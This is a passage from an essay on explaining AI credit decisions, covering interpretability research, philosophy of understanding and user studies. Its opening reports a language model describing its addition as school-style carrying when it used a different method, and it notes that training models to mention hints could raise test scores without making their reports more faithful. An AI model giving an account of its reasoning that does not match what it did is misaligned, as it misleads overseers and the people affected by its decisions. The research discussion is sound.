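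When the model was asked for 36 + 59, it answered 95. Lindsey and colleagues found that it used two paths in parallel. One estimated the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

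Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers traced the computation again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths.

A trace through a stand-in model could be wrong, so they also intervened in the original model. In a text where the same last-digit feature helped predict the year 1995, they replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, and the prediction changed to 1998. Other models don't use the school method either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a spiral, and proposed that the models add by rotating it, somewhat like the hands of a clock.

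The model's explanation describes a valid way to reach 95, so someone who checked the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. But it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how the model might fail. They would look for mistakes in carrying. If the approximate path gave 88 instead of 92, however, the two paths together would suggest 85, which is off by ten.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through a separate process that rewards correct predictions. Its explanation therefore need not match its method. By the same reasoning, a model that has read thousands of refusal letters could write a typical one regardless of what caused its own refusal.

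### People misreport their reasons too

One possible defence is that human decision-makers explain themselves no better. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four identical pairs of stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

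In another study, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". This made them more likely to say "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the average frequency of the expected words rose from 10 to 20 percent. When asked why they had said "Tide", students said, for example, that it was the best-known brand or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer their reasons from general beliefs about causes, without observing their own thinking. People who had only read about the experiments predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. The addition case is very similar, because the model described the standard way to add instead of what it had done. On this theory, people's reports are accurate when the real cause happens to be plausible, and the same may be true of language models.

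Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also questioned people after the choice. A chain of thought is a different kind of evidence from the shoppers' explanations because it comes before the answer and can help produce it.

The comparison also fails in a way that matters more for regulation, because a lender can reset a model, change the input and ask again as often as it likes, which nobody can do with a shopper choosing stockings. That people misreport their reasons is therefore a poor excuse for relying on a model's own account of its reasons. Developers can also train a model to mention the kinds of hint that researchers use, and Zaman and Srivastava warn that hint tests encourage this. The model would then score better on those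 tests without necessarily reporting its other reasons more faithfully.

### What research on model internals offers

A regulator might want to examine a model's internal computation instead of relying on the model's account of its reasons. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method for doing this gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. That is impressive for basic research, but it falls short of a legal duty to explain decisions to every refused applicant.

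Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such methods help predict a model's behaviour. They gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it how likely the edit was to change what the model did. Some agents could also use one of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled concepts. None of the tools improved the predictions. The result held with agents from three model families, and after another model searched overnight for better ways to use the tools.

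The outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but not that one caused the other. For one tool, only 0.6 percent of the relevant outputs explicitly stated this connection. A refusal letter would need to state it. The tools may still be useful to a regulator, because they have helped auditors find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test methods that alter a model's internals, such as the one Lindsey and colleagues used on the last-digit feature.

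Editing the prompt and running the model again was the method that worked. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, misread a short piece of code that picks a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min". When an investigating agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, which showed that the original names had caused most of the errors.

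A full investigation takes 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about $1 to $2, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper investigating model. Without the cheaper model, a lender that refused 100,000 people a year would spend $100,000 to $200,000 a year to investigate every refusal, which seems affordable. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the written summaries of these investigations are often partly wrong, so the lender should base its letters on the measured results.

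With training, models could also predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour, and the skill carried over to new kinds of prompt. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker, mixed results. The lender has little need for predictions about edits, since it can make an edit and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so it might refuse an applicant on one run and approve her on the next. Her refusal would then be partly due to chance, which no list of her features could convey. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues relay a similar concern from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, that people can't critically assess results they can't understand, explain or reproduce.

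### A language model as the explainer

A lender can keep its scorecard and use a language model only to explain the results. Meske and colleagues propose something similar, which they call "Explanatory AI". In their example, a system recommends a change in medication and lists SHAP values for age, blood pressure and kidney function. A nurse wants to know why the change makes clinical sense. A language model could explain this in her own language, at a level suited to her training, and answer her questions.

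Meske and colleagues observed and interviewed six nursing staff in German home care and interviewed six AI experts. From this work they derived ten design principles, which they illustrate with mock-ups. The study is reasonable evidence of what people want from an explanation. They present their approach as a complement to existing methods and acknowledge that it is still unclear how to keep the explanations faithful and who is responsible when a clear but imperfect explanation informs a serious decision.

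The refused applicant could benefit a great deal from a language model because, unlike a printed notice, it can adjust its explanation to her reply. If she wrote back that her income was a fixed pension, the new explanation could leave out the advice about earning more and cover her cards and credit history instead.

But answering "Why does this make sense?", as Meske and colleagues want, means assuming that the decision does make sense. If the lender had recorded her income wrongly, a good explainer could still make the refusal sound reasonable. It could probably also have given a medical reason for the pneumonia model's treating asthma as protective.

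A clear letter can also rest on a bad attribution. Suppose the lender gives the language model LIME's fitted formula for this applicant and asks for a friendly letter. It writes:

*A higher income alone would have brought your score to about 645, just short of the 650 we require.*

The sentence is easy to understand and follows from the formula, but on the real scorecard she would have scored 650 and got the loan. Follow-up questions wouldn't expose the error, because the formula gives the right decision for the other six combinations of changes she could ask about. If she later found a better-paid job, she might not reapply.

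Giving the language model access to the scorecard can fix this, but improving its writing can't. The lender could let the language model run the scorecard whenever the applicant asks what would happen if something changed, and have an ordinary program check every score in the reply before sending it. This would also work with an opaque model in place of the scorecard, since it requires only the model's outputs. However, the applicant would get answers only to the questions she thinks to ask.

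## What understanding requires beyond an explanation

A lender that checks every score in its letters can make sure an applicant reads only true statements, but whether she understands them is a separate question with no agreed answer. Speith and colleagues (2024) say it is unclear what it means to understand an AI system, and they call this a roadblock for explainable AI. In their account, ethicists and lawyers demand understanding and computer scientists offer methods to produce it, but they have no shared idea of what it is.

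According to Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, most philosophers who study understanding agree that it comes in degrees, that it is more than an "aha!" feeling, and that a person can have it while believing some things that are false. They disagree about what a person needs in addition to an explanation in order to understand something.

### Grasp, skill and useful falsehoods

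Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, argues that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it, and that science has no other route to understanding. On this view, a person can have an explanation and still not understand, because they have not grasped it. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, repeats a standard example of a child who knows from an adult that faulty wiring caused a fire but cannot explain how wiring could start one.

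"Grasp" is a metaphor, and Strevens (2024) tries to replace it with a more definite account in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*. Roughly, a person grasps a property to the extent that she can recognise instances of it. Suppose the refused applicant owes 52 percent of her card limit and can't tell whether this counts as high card use. Then she has not fully grasped one of the reasons she was refused, though she can repeat it word for word.

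Henk de Regt, a Dutch philosopher of science, emphasizes skill. In the account he developed with Dennis Dieks, scientists need a theory that is intelligible to them, which they show by seeing roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. The same formula may therefore be intelligible to a loan officer but useless to an applicant. According to the Brain Inspired podcast's summary of his view, *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, this kind of understanding doesn't depend on a feeling or on the theory being true.

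Catherine Elgin goes further in defending the use of false models. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they never interacted. No such gas exists, but students who learn the law understand real gases better. Elgin calls such models "true enough". Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), takes from her three ways a model can be true enough: it may be approximately true, wrong only in irrelevant respects, or wrong only about cases that nobody cares about. Elgin still holds that understanding requires skill in using the information one has.

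### Three versions of the applicant

Suppose the applicant can recite the three reasons in her refusal notice but has no idea what would happen if her income rose. All three philosophers would say she does not understand her refusal. She is like the child who has heard about the wiring. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* also treats understanding as an ability, which people show by answering such what-if questions correctly.

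Wei turns degrees of understanding into a formal logic with numbered levels. At level 1, a person has an explanation. At level 2, which corresponds to everyday understanding, she also has an explanation of why the first one explains. The applicant would reach level 2 if she could say how her three marks add up to a refusal. Wei grades explanations of the form "either this or that" lower because they show only that some reason exists. A letter that said "one or more of the following reasons applied" would have this defect.

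Suppose instead that she has never seen the formula but has a rule of thumb. She starts at 720 and subtracts 65 points for low income, 55 for high card use and 20 for a short history. The rule is false because it leaves out the joint penalty, but it predicts well. It gives her own score of 580 exactly, comes within 5 points for five of the other seven kinds of applicant, and is 20 points too high for the remaining two. It also predicts the right decision for every kind except people with high card use, a short history and a sufficient income. The rule gives them 645, but the lender scores them at 650 and approves the loan. She would join this group if she found a better-paid job.

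On Strevens's account, the applicant doesn't understand her refusal, or not fully, because the explanation she grasps is incorrect. De Regt could credit her with a good deal of understanding, since she uses the rule skilfully. Elgin's answer depends on what the applicant needs. The rule is true enough if her income is a fixed pension, because the one case it gets wrong will never arise for her, but it isn't true enough if she is about to change jobs.

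A false rule can predict perfectly. Suppose again that all the lender's low-income applicants, and no others, live in one postcode area. Someone who thinks the lender deducts points for the postcode rather than for income will predict every applicant's score exactly. But she will wrongly expect applicants to gain points by moving out of the area. Predicting the outcomes of actual cases is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than predicting the effect of a change.

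In the last version, the applicant knows the full formula and can work out any score, but she doesn't see why low income should count. It would be odd to say that she fails to understand her refusal, since she could explain it better than many loan officers. What she lacks isn't in the formula at all. She doesn't know whether people with low incomes really default more often, or why they would. (If she means that it is unfair to count income, she is asking for a justification, which is a different thing again.)

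### The model, the decision and the world

Her case shows that "understanding the AI" can mean understanding at least three things: the model, a particular decision, or the part of the world that the model predicts, which for the scorecard is whether people repay loans. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) notes that philosophers use different terms for some of these. Explaining a single output gives "understanding-why", while a simplified account of the whole model aims at "objectual understanding", the kind people have of a subject.

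People can understand a model, one of its decisions, or why borrowers default without understanding the other two. A loan officer may know the scorecard by heart but not know that a clerk entered an applicant's income wrongly, so he understands the model but not why she was refused. If the applicant learns that a high enough income would have raised her score to 650, she understands something about her refusal but very little about the model, and neither she nor the officer has learned why borrowers default.

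### Does opacity prevent understanding?

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it models. In her view, opacity is mostly not to blame, so a model that nobody can follow could still help people understand what it models.

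Her first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which nobody finds opaque. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a board and moved any coin when more than 70 percent of the coins around it were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated, even though the rule let a coin stay where its own kind was in the minority. This showed how segregation *could* arise from mild preferences, but not that real cities became segregated this way. Researchers gathered some limited evidence for that only years later. Learning how a programmer had coded the model, or whether Schelling had used a computer at all, didn't improve anyone's understanding of cities.

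Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One network identifies melanoma from photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how the look of a mole relates to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least on the mostly white skin in its training data.
- Deep Patient, trained on the records of some 700,000 patients, predicts 78 medical problems. Medical knowledge supports part of what it does, but it had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which suggests that it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
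- The last network guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures of each person, it reached an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its designers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also picked up grooming habits and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones.

The three cases are equally opaque but differ in the understanding they offer, so Sullivan concludes that the difference is due to the evidence. She thinks, however, that people will learn little from a model if they know only its inputs and outputs.

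One reply is that Sullivan has set the bar low. Much of what she credits to opaque models is "how-possibly" explanation, an account of how something might come about. According to Oh and Jin (2026) in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Räz and Beisbart hold that this gives at most a weaker form of understanding than identifying the real mechanism. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions the comparison with Schelling and treats machine learning models as phenomenological, meaning that they fit the observed pattern without representing what produces it. If that is right, more evidence might not help as much as Sullivan hopes, because a network's weights may not give researchers a mechanism to look for, as Schelling's model does for cities.

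Sullivan has since qualified the argument. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she argues that where mistakes would do more harm, people need stronger outside evidence for a model and more transparency about how it works.

Oh and Jin argue that even a good explanation of the model can't supply the missing link. Accuracy tests compare the model's predictions with what happened, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither kind of test examines how the world produces the outcome. For example, one scorecard might deduct points for low income, while another deducts the same points for the postcode where all the low-income applicants live. If they give every past borrower the same score, they are equally accurate. Each can have a perfectly faithful explanation, even though one explanation cites income and the other cites the postcode.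 The lender's records can't show which of these, if either, makes people default. The lender would need outside evidence, such as what happens to borrowers who move. Similarly, doctors could interpret the asthma term in the pneumonia model only because they already knew how hospitals treated asthmatic patients.

Sullivan's argument is about understanding the world, and she accepts that opacity can stop people from understanding how a model works. Her argument therefore doesn't justify a lender's use of an opaque model. A refused applicant usually wants to know how the model handled her application, and she cannot learn that from research on borrowers.

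### Simplified explanations as idealisations

Explaining an opaque model usually means simplifying it, and some critics think that the simplified version can't give any real understanding. Fleisher calls this the rationalisation objection and reconstructs it as an argument:

1. A post-hoc explanation is a model that computes something different from the original.
2. It is imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes predicts a different output.
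3. An explanation that computes something different and is imperfectly faithful probably gives no significant understanding.
4. Therefore, post-hoc explanations give no significant understanding.

Fleisher grants that LIME, for example, replaces a network with a simple linear formula that makes mistakes, but disputes premise 3, which would also count against much of science. The ideal gas law misdescribes how molecules behave and gives inaccurate predictions at high pressure. To explain why vampire bats feed neighbours that have failed to find blood, biologists use a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Scientists learn from such deliberate falsehoods, which they call idealisations.

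According to Fleisher, idealisations help in three ways, and LIME's simplifications can do the same. They make a model simple enough to follow. They flag what doesn't matter by giving it an obviously false value, as when LIME greys out the parts of a photograph that had little influence on the output. They also isolate one pattern from many, as when LIME is limited to small changes to a case. Fleisher claims only that nothing rules out successful uses of these methods in principle, and admits that a bad model can be simple too and that such uses may be rare at present, given how often the methods produce conflicting results.

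Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts the comparison with science but asks whether current methods meet the same standard. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This simplification overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later removed it. On one influential view, which Strevens developed, an idealisation may distort only things that make no difference to the outcome. Sullivan derives three possible tests from this view. The refused applicant's rule of thumb is a rounded version of LIME's formula, which gets mixed results on these tests.

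| Test | What it requires | Result for LIME's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Map | The explanation gives the same decision as the model for every input | Fails, because it refuses people with high card use, a short history and a sufficient income |
| Elimination | Removing whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the decision unchanged | Passes if the lender drops short history as the least important reason, since she would still score only 600 without that mark |
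| Probability | One of the other tests holds often enough | Gives the right decision for 87 percent of the variants that LIME sampled around her case |

Sullivan doubts that even 80 percent agreement is enough for someone who wants the actual reason for a decision, though it might be enough for a developer looking for bugs. The applicant's case supports this doubt. The 13 percent of errors all concern people whose income is sufficient and whose other two marks remain, so the formula misleads her if she asks, as she may well do, whether raising her income alone would change the decision.

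The most important issue in this dispute is whether recipients know where the simplification stops being reliable. Physicists know that the gas law fails at high pressure, and they use another equation there. Sullivan thinks the law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where the idealisations lie. Páez likewise requires simplified models to be "absolutely transparent about their limitations". Fleisher's own account of flagging also relies on a competent user recognising the falsehood at once. Users can see that a greyed-out background doesn't mean the photograph was grey, but an applicant who reads that a higher income would bring her to "about 645" has no way to tell that this is the false part.

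So Fleisher is right that premise 3 doesn't hold as a general rule, but rejecting it doesn't justify any particular explanation. A lender that used LIME's formula would have to show that the formula's errors don't affect what the applicant wants to know, or tell her where they do. Adding one sentence would be enough here: "This summary slightly understates the effect of a higher income, which could be enough for approval."

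Counterfactual explanations need the same scrutiny, even though their supporters often say they can't be false because they come from the model itself. Sullivan replies that someone still has to choose which ones to mention, and that this choice implies the others don't matter. If a letter mentions only income, it implies to a pensioner who can't raise hers that the one change she could make doesn't matter.

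Páez would rather stop arguing about what counts as an explanation. He thinks the notion philosophers of science use doesn't fit opaque models, so researchers should adopt any method that gives people objective understanding. For example, an applicant who studies the table of eight scores can work out what any change would do, even though the table doesn't explain anyone's refusal. Strevens could answer that she understands because the table lets her construct explanations, but this disagreement makes little practical difference. Whether the understanding has to be objective matters more. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) argues that an account's value also lies in guiding effective action, for which plausibility and usefulness count. That is a reasonable aim for a decision aid, but a false account that has guided an applicant well may stop working when her circumstances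 change.

### The case for giving up on explanation

Afroogh and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the flaws of simplified explanations and want expert verification to replace post-hoc explanation. They do not extend this criticism to interpretable models, and they accept that post-hoc methods help developers debug.

They name three gaps in explanations of deep networks. The *knowledge gap* is between developers, who think in terms such as SHAP values, and experts in other fields, who don't. A good saliency map of a mammogram highlights the lesion the radiologist has already found, but doesn't help her decide whether to do a biopsy. The *interpretation gap* is between the explanation and what the model does. A radiologist may take highlighted pixels for diseased tissue when the network was responding to a scanner artefact. The *validation gap* is between correlations and causes. A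 model may find that patients' response to a treatment correlates with their socioeconomic status, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know about the disease.

These gaps are real, and the validation gap is close to the problem that Oh and Jin describe. But Afroogh and colleagues also argue that post-hoc explanation logically defeats itself. A perfect copy of the original model would be unnecessary, they argue, while an imperfect copy would have an opaque relation to the original, so explaining that relation would require a third model, then perhaps a fourth, and so on without end.

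If idealisations can give understanding, the endless series doesn't begin. The ideal gas law doesn't match real gases either, but physicists could use it without an endless series of theories. They needed to know where it fails, which they learned from measurements and more accurate equations. A lender can likewise compare LIME's formula with the scorecard's actual outputs. If the scorecard has hundreds of features, the lender could check only a sample, which leaves some uncertainty but doesn't require a third model.

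An explanation that matches a model's decisions perfectly can still be useful. The one-sentence rule about low income and another mark matches every decision the scorecard makes, and it still helps people who have the formula in front of them. A refused applicant wants to know how the decision depends on her circumstances, and the rule tells her exactly that. Afroogh and colleagues could object that the rule doesn't work as the scorecard does, since it involves no points, and their definition of faithfulness requires similar internal processes. That requirement seems too strict for the applicant's purposes.

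Their argument therefore assumes that an imperfect copy can't give understanding, which Fleisher denies. The interpretation gap is a stronger objection to Fleisher's defence, because people who don't know where an idealisation ends fill in the rest with their own assumptions. That is a strong reason to make providers disclose the limits of an explanation.

### Abilities as evidence

Speith and colleagues propose defining understanding in AI in terms of abilities. Under Fleisher's working definition, which is also based on abilities, a person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation of it and can use and manipulate the causal information it contains. A practical advantage of such definitions is that abilities can be tested. Zhong points out that whether a recipient has understood is an empirical question that can't be answered by displaying information about a model.

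The table gives five questions that a tester could put to the three versions of the applicant.

| Question | Correct answer | She recites the notice | She has the rule of thumb | She knows the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counted against you? | All three marks | Right | Right | Right |
| Would paying off your cards be enough? | No, you would score 640 | Can't say | Right | Right |
| Would a sufficient income be enough? | Yes, you would score 650 | Can't say | Wrong | Right |
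| Would a permanent contract at the same pay help? | No | Can't say | Right | Right |
| Why do people with low incomes default more often, if they do? | This takes evidence about borrowers | Can't say | Can't say | Can't say |

The question about what counted against her tests only memory. The one about defaults is about the world rather than the lender's model, so a lender shouldn't have to prepare applicants for it in a refusal letter. Of the other questions, only the one about income exposes the false rule of thumb. A tester therefore has to look for cases where the model and the most likely misconceptions give different answers. Strevens's idea of recognition suggests another task, in which the tester shows the applicant a card statement and asks whether the lender would count the balance as high.

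How much a refused loan applicant needs to understand depends on what the understanding is for. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) proposes that a requirement for understanding should state its purpose, who has to understand what, how deeply, with what help, and what would count as evidence. Most of these are specified by a rule that refused applicants must be able to tell from the letter alone what would get them the loan. The word "alone" matters because an applicant with an online calculator could answer every question about her own score and still understand nothing. That would be enough if the purpose were only to help her qualify next time, but she would struggle to notice if the calculator had the wrong income for her.

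## What experiments show about explanations and understanding

An applicant can sincerely believe that she understands her refusal and still be unable to say what would have changed it. Psychologists found this kind of overconfidence long before anyone studied explanations of AI. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zips and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then did the following:

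1. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items.
2. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items worked.
3. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism.
4. They read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. That makes sense, because people who don't know a country's capital notice as soon as they try to name it, but they can use a zip for years without noticing that they don't know how it works.

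*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. They may also think they understand a system because they can name its parts, as the refused applicant can name all three factors that counted against her.

Meyers and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. People may therefore lower their ratings because trying to explain almost anything makes them more modest in general, and not only because they have found a particular gap in their knowledge. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as AI makes answers easier to get, because people may think they know whatever they can quickly look up.

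### The illusion with a loan model

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people who read SHAP explanations in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*. Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending site. For each of 16 loan requests, they saw a random forest's estimate of the default risk and coloured cells showing how much each feature raised or lowered that estimate. They could also view more requests and invent their own. Forty people took part under supervision and 107 took part online.

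Participants rated their understanding on a seven-point scale. A 4 meant they knew which features mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they also knew how much particular values mattered and how features interacted.

| When participants rated themselves | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
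| After describing the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of their understanding | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions, most of which asked what risk the model would predict for a new request. The supervised group got 2.85 right on average and the online group 2.66, while guessing would have averaged 1.86. So both groups had learned only a little about the model. The online group ended up rating its understanding lower than it had before seeing any explanation.

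Writing about the model lowered ratings significantly only in the supervised group, which spent longer on the writing. A lender that asked applicants to explain the refusal in their own words might therefore uncover little overconfidence unless the applicants made an effort or somebody marked their answers. Chromik and colleagues didn't test anyone who had seen only the predictions, so their study can't show how much the explanations improved people's actual understanding. It does show that people felt the explanations had helped before they had good evidence that they had.

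### Ratings and tests

Researchers use the word "understanding" for several quantities, some of which come from tests and some from questionnaires.

| What researchers measure | How they measure it | Example for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to predict the model | Ask for its output on a new case | What would someone with only a low income score? |
| Ability to spot errors | Include a case that the model gets wrong, and see whether people correct it | Does she notice that the lender has the wrong income for her? |
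| Grasp of changes | Alter an input and ask what happens to the output | Would paying off her cards be enough? |
| Self-rated understanding | Ask people how well they understand | Does she think she knows why she was refused? |
| Satisfaction | Ask whether the explanation was clear or detailed enough | Does she like the letter? |
| Trust | Ask how much confidence people have in the system | Does she think the lender's system is reliable? |
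| Reliance | Observe how often people follow the system's advice | Does a loan officer follow the score? |

An explanation can score well on questionnaires without giving people understanding. For example, a letter that falsely blamed unstable employment could do well on all of them and still leave the applicant unable to answer any question about how changes would affect the decision.

Many studies report only the questionnaire results. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested explanations that a language model wrote to accompany charts about an AI system's decisions. Among 128 people, the explanations raised self-rated understanding by 0.47 standard deviations of the individual changes, and trust by 0.39. People whose self-rated understanding rose more also tended to report a larger rise in trust. These are respectable effects on what people believed about themselves and the system, but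 a fluent, false explanation might also produce them.

The link between explainability and trust is also weaker than many frameworks assume. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between the two, so differences in explainability would account for about 4 percent of the variation in trust. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys or questionnaires. Atf and Lewis also describe a project in Vienna whose participants used a tool to calculate their carbon footprints. The participants appreciated the detailed account of the calculation but trusted the tool mainly because they believed researchers had made it rather than a company seeking profit.

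Even an explanation without content may raise trust. The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment in which Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the person had only five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60 percent of people agreed. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93 percent agreed.

Malin Eiband and colleagues tried something similar in 2019 with a program that recommended food. They divided 30 people into groups that got no explanation, an empty one or a real one. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. With so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so the result is only weak evidence that people respond more to the presence of an explanation than to its content.

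Empty explanations may work less well in a refusal letter. In Langer's experiment, an empty reason made no difference when the person asking to jump the queue had 20 pages to copy. People may pay more attention to a reason when they have more to lose, and a refused applicant has more at stake than someone waiting for a photocopier.

### Visible models and missed mistakes

If post-hoc explanations can mislead, one alternative is to show people a simple model directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this helps. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants used a model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments.

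In the first experiment, the model used either two features or all eight, and participants saw either how it calculated its prediction or only the result. Everyone saw the same eight facts about the same apartments. For typical apartments, they also saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and finally gave their own estimate of the price. This yields two measures. If m is the model's prediction, g is the participant's guess at it and p is the participant's own estimate of the price, then

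simulation error = |m − g|

deviation = |m − p|

A low simulation error means that the person can predict the model's output. A low deviation means that the person follows that output, which is good when the model is right and bad when it is wrong.

People who could see the workings of the two-feature model predicted its output better than any other group. This is the clearest evidence that simple, visible models help people understand how a model behaves. But in the first two experiments, people who could see the workings of the eight-feature model were the worst at predicting its output, so visibility alone was not enough.

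Understanding the model did not lead people to use it better. The model was more accurate than the participants on typical apartments, so they would have gained by following it more closely. But those who saw the simple model followed it no more closely than those who saw only the output of the complex one. They reported more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower apartment prices.

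The last result is more worrying. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of how many bedrooms the apartment had, so it greatly overvalued a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the calculation stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't, and the second experiment found the same effect.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that participants were so focused on the visible numbers that they overlooked the unusual apartments. Two further experiments supported this. In one, people estimated all the prices before learning about the model, and those who saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants read a note that pointed out the unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings nearly disappeared.

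A loan officer could make the same mistake with the applicant who has just moved to the country and scores 680. He can check that 700 − 20 is 680, but the correct arithmetic may distract him from her missing credit record. It would probably help if he had to judge the application before seeing the score, or if the lender's software flagged her case as unusual.

The third experiment also measured how much people changed their minds:

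weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.3 million has moved three quarters of the way toward the prediction, so the weight is 0.75. Again, the weight did not differ meaningfully between the simple visible model and the complex hidden one.

### Better decisions or more agreement?

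*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people follow an AI's good advice and reject its bad advice. The study used three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. People and AI together did better than either did alone, but adding explanations didn't increase this advantage. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

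People can change their behaviour this much without any effect on accuracy, as a simple example shows. Suppose a loan officer and a model disagree about 20 applicants, and each is right in ten of those cases. If the officer defers to the model half the time, regardless of who is right, he makes ten correct decisions, five by deferring and five by keeping to his own judgement. If explanations persuade him to defer 80 percent of the time, still regardless of who is right, he makes eight correct decisions by deferring and two by keeping to his own judgement, so the total is still ten.

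If the model is instead right about 15 of the 20, the same increase in agreement raises the expected number of correct decisions from 10 to 13, even though the officer is no better at telling good advice from bad. Bansal and colleagues note that earlier studies had found that explanations improved results only when the AI alone outperformed both the person alone and the two working together. In such a study, a person usually does best by agreeing with the AI, so anything that makes people agree more will appear to help.

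Recent reviews also find only modest benefits from explanations. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) combined the results of experiments on classification tasks. People performed better with AI support that included explanations, but the explanations were not the main reason. The type of explanation hardly mattered. A study's risk of bias did affect the result, which is a reason to be cautious about the more positive findings.

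*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a larger analysis by Haag with 4,589 participants, compares explained AI support with decisions made without any AI. This comparison measures the combined effect of the AI's advice and its explanation, so it can't isolate the effect of the explanation. For example, if people were right 70 percent of the time alone, 80 percent with AI advice and 81 percent with explained advice, the comparison would show an 11-point gain, even though the explanation added only one point.

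Some experiments isolate the effect of explanations and find a clear benefit. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) compared AI advice with and without heatmaps, which highlight the suspicious part of an image. Workers at an electronics factory looked for defective products, and radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The heatmaps improved the factory workers' performance by 7.7 percentage points and the radiologists' by 4.7.

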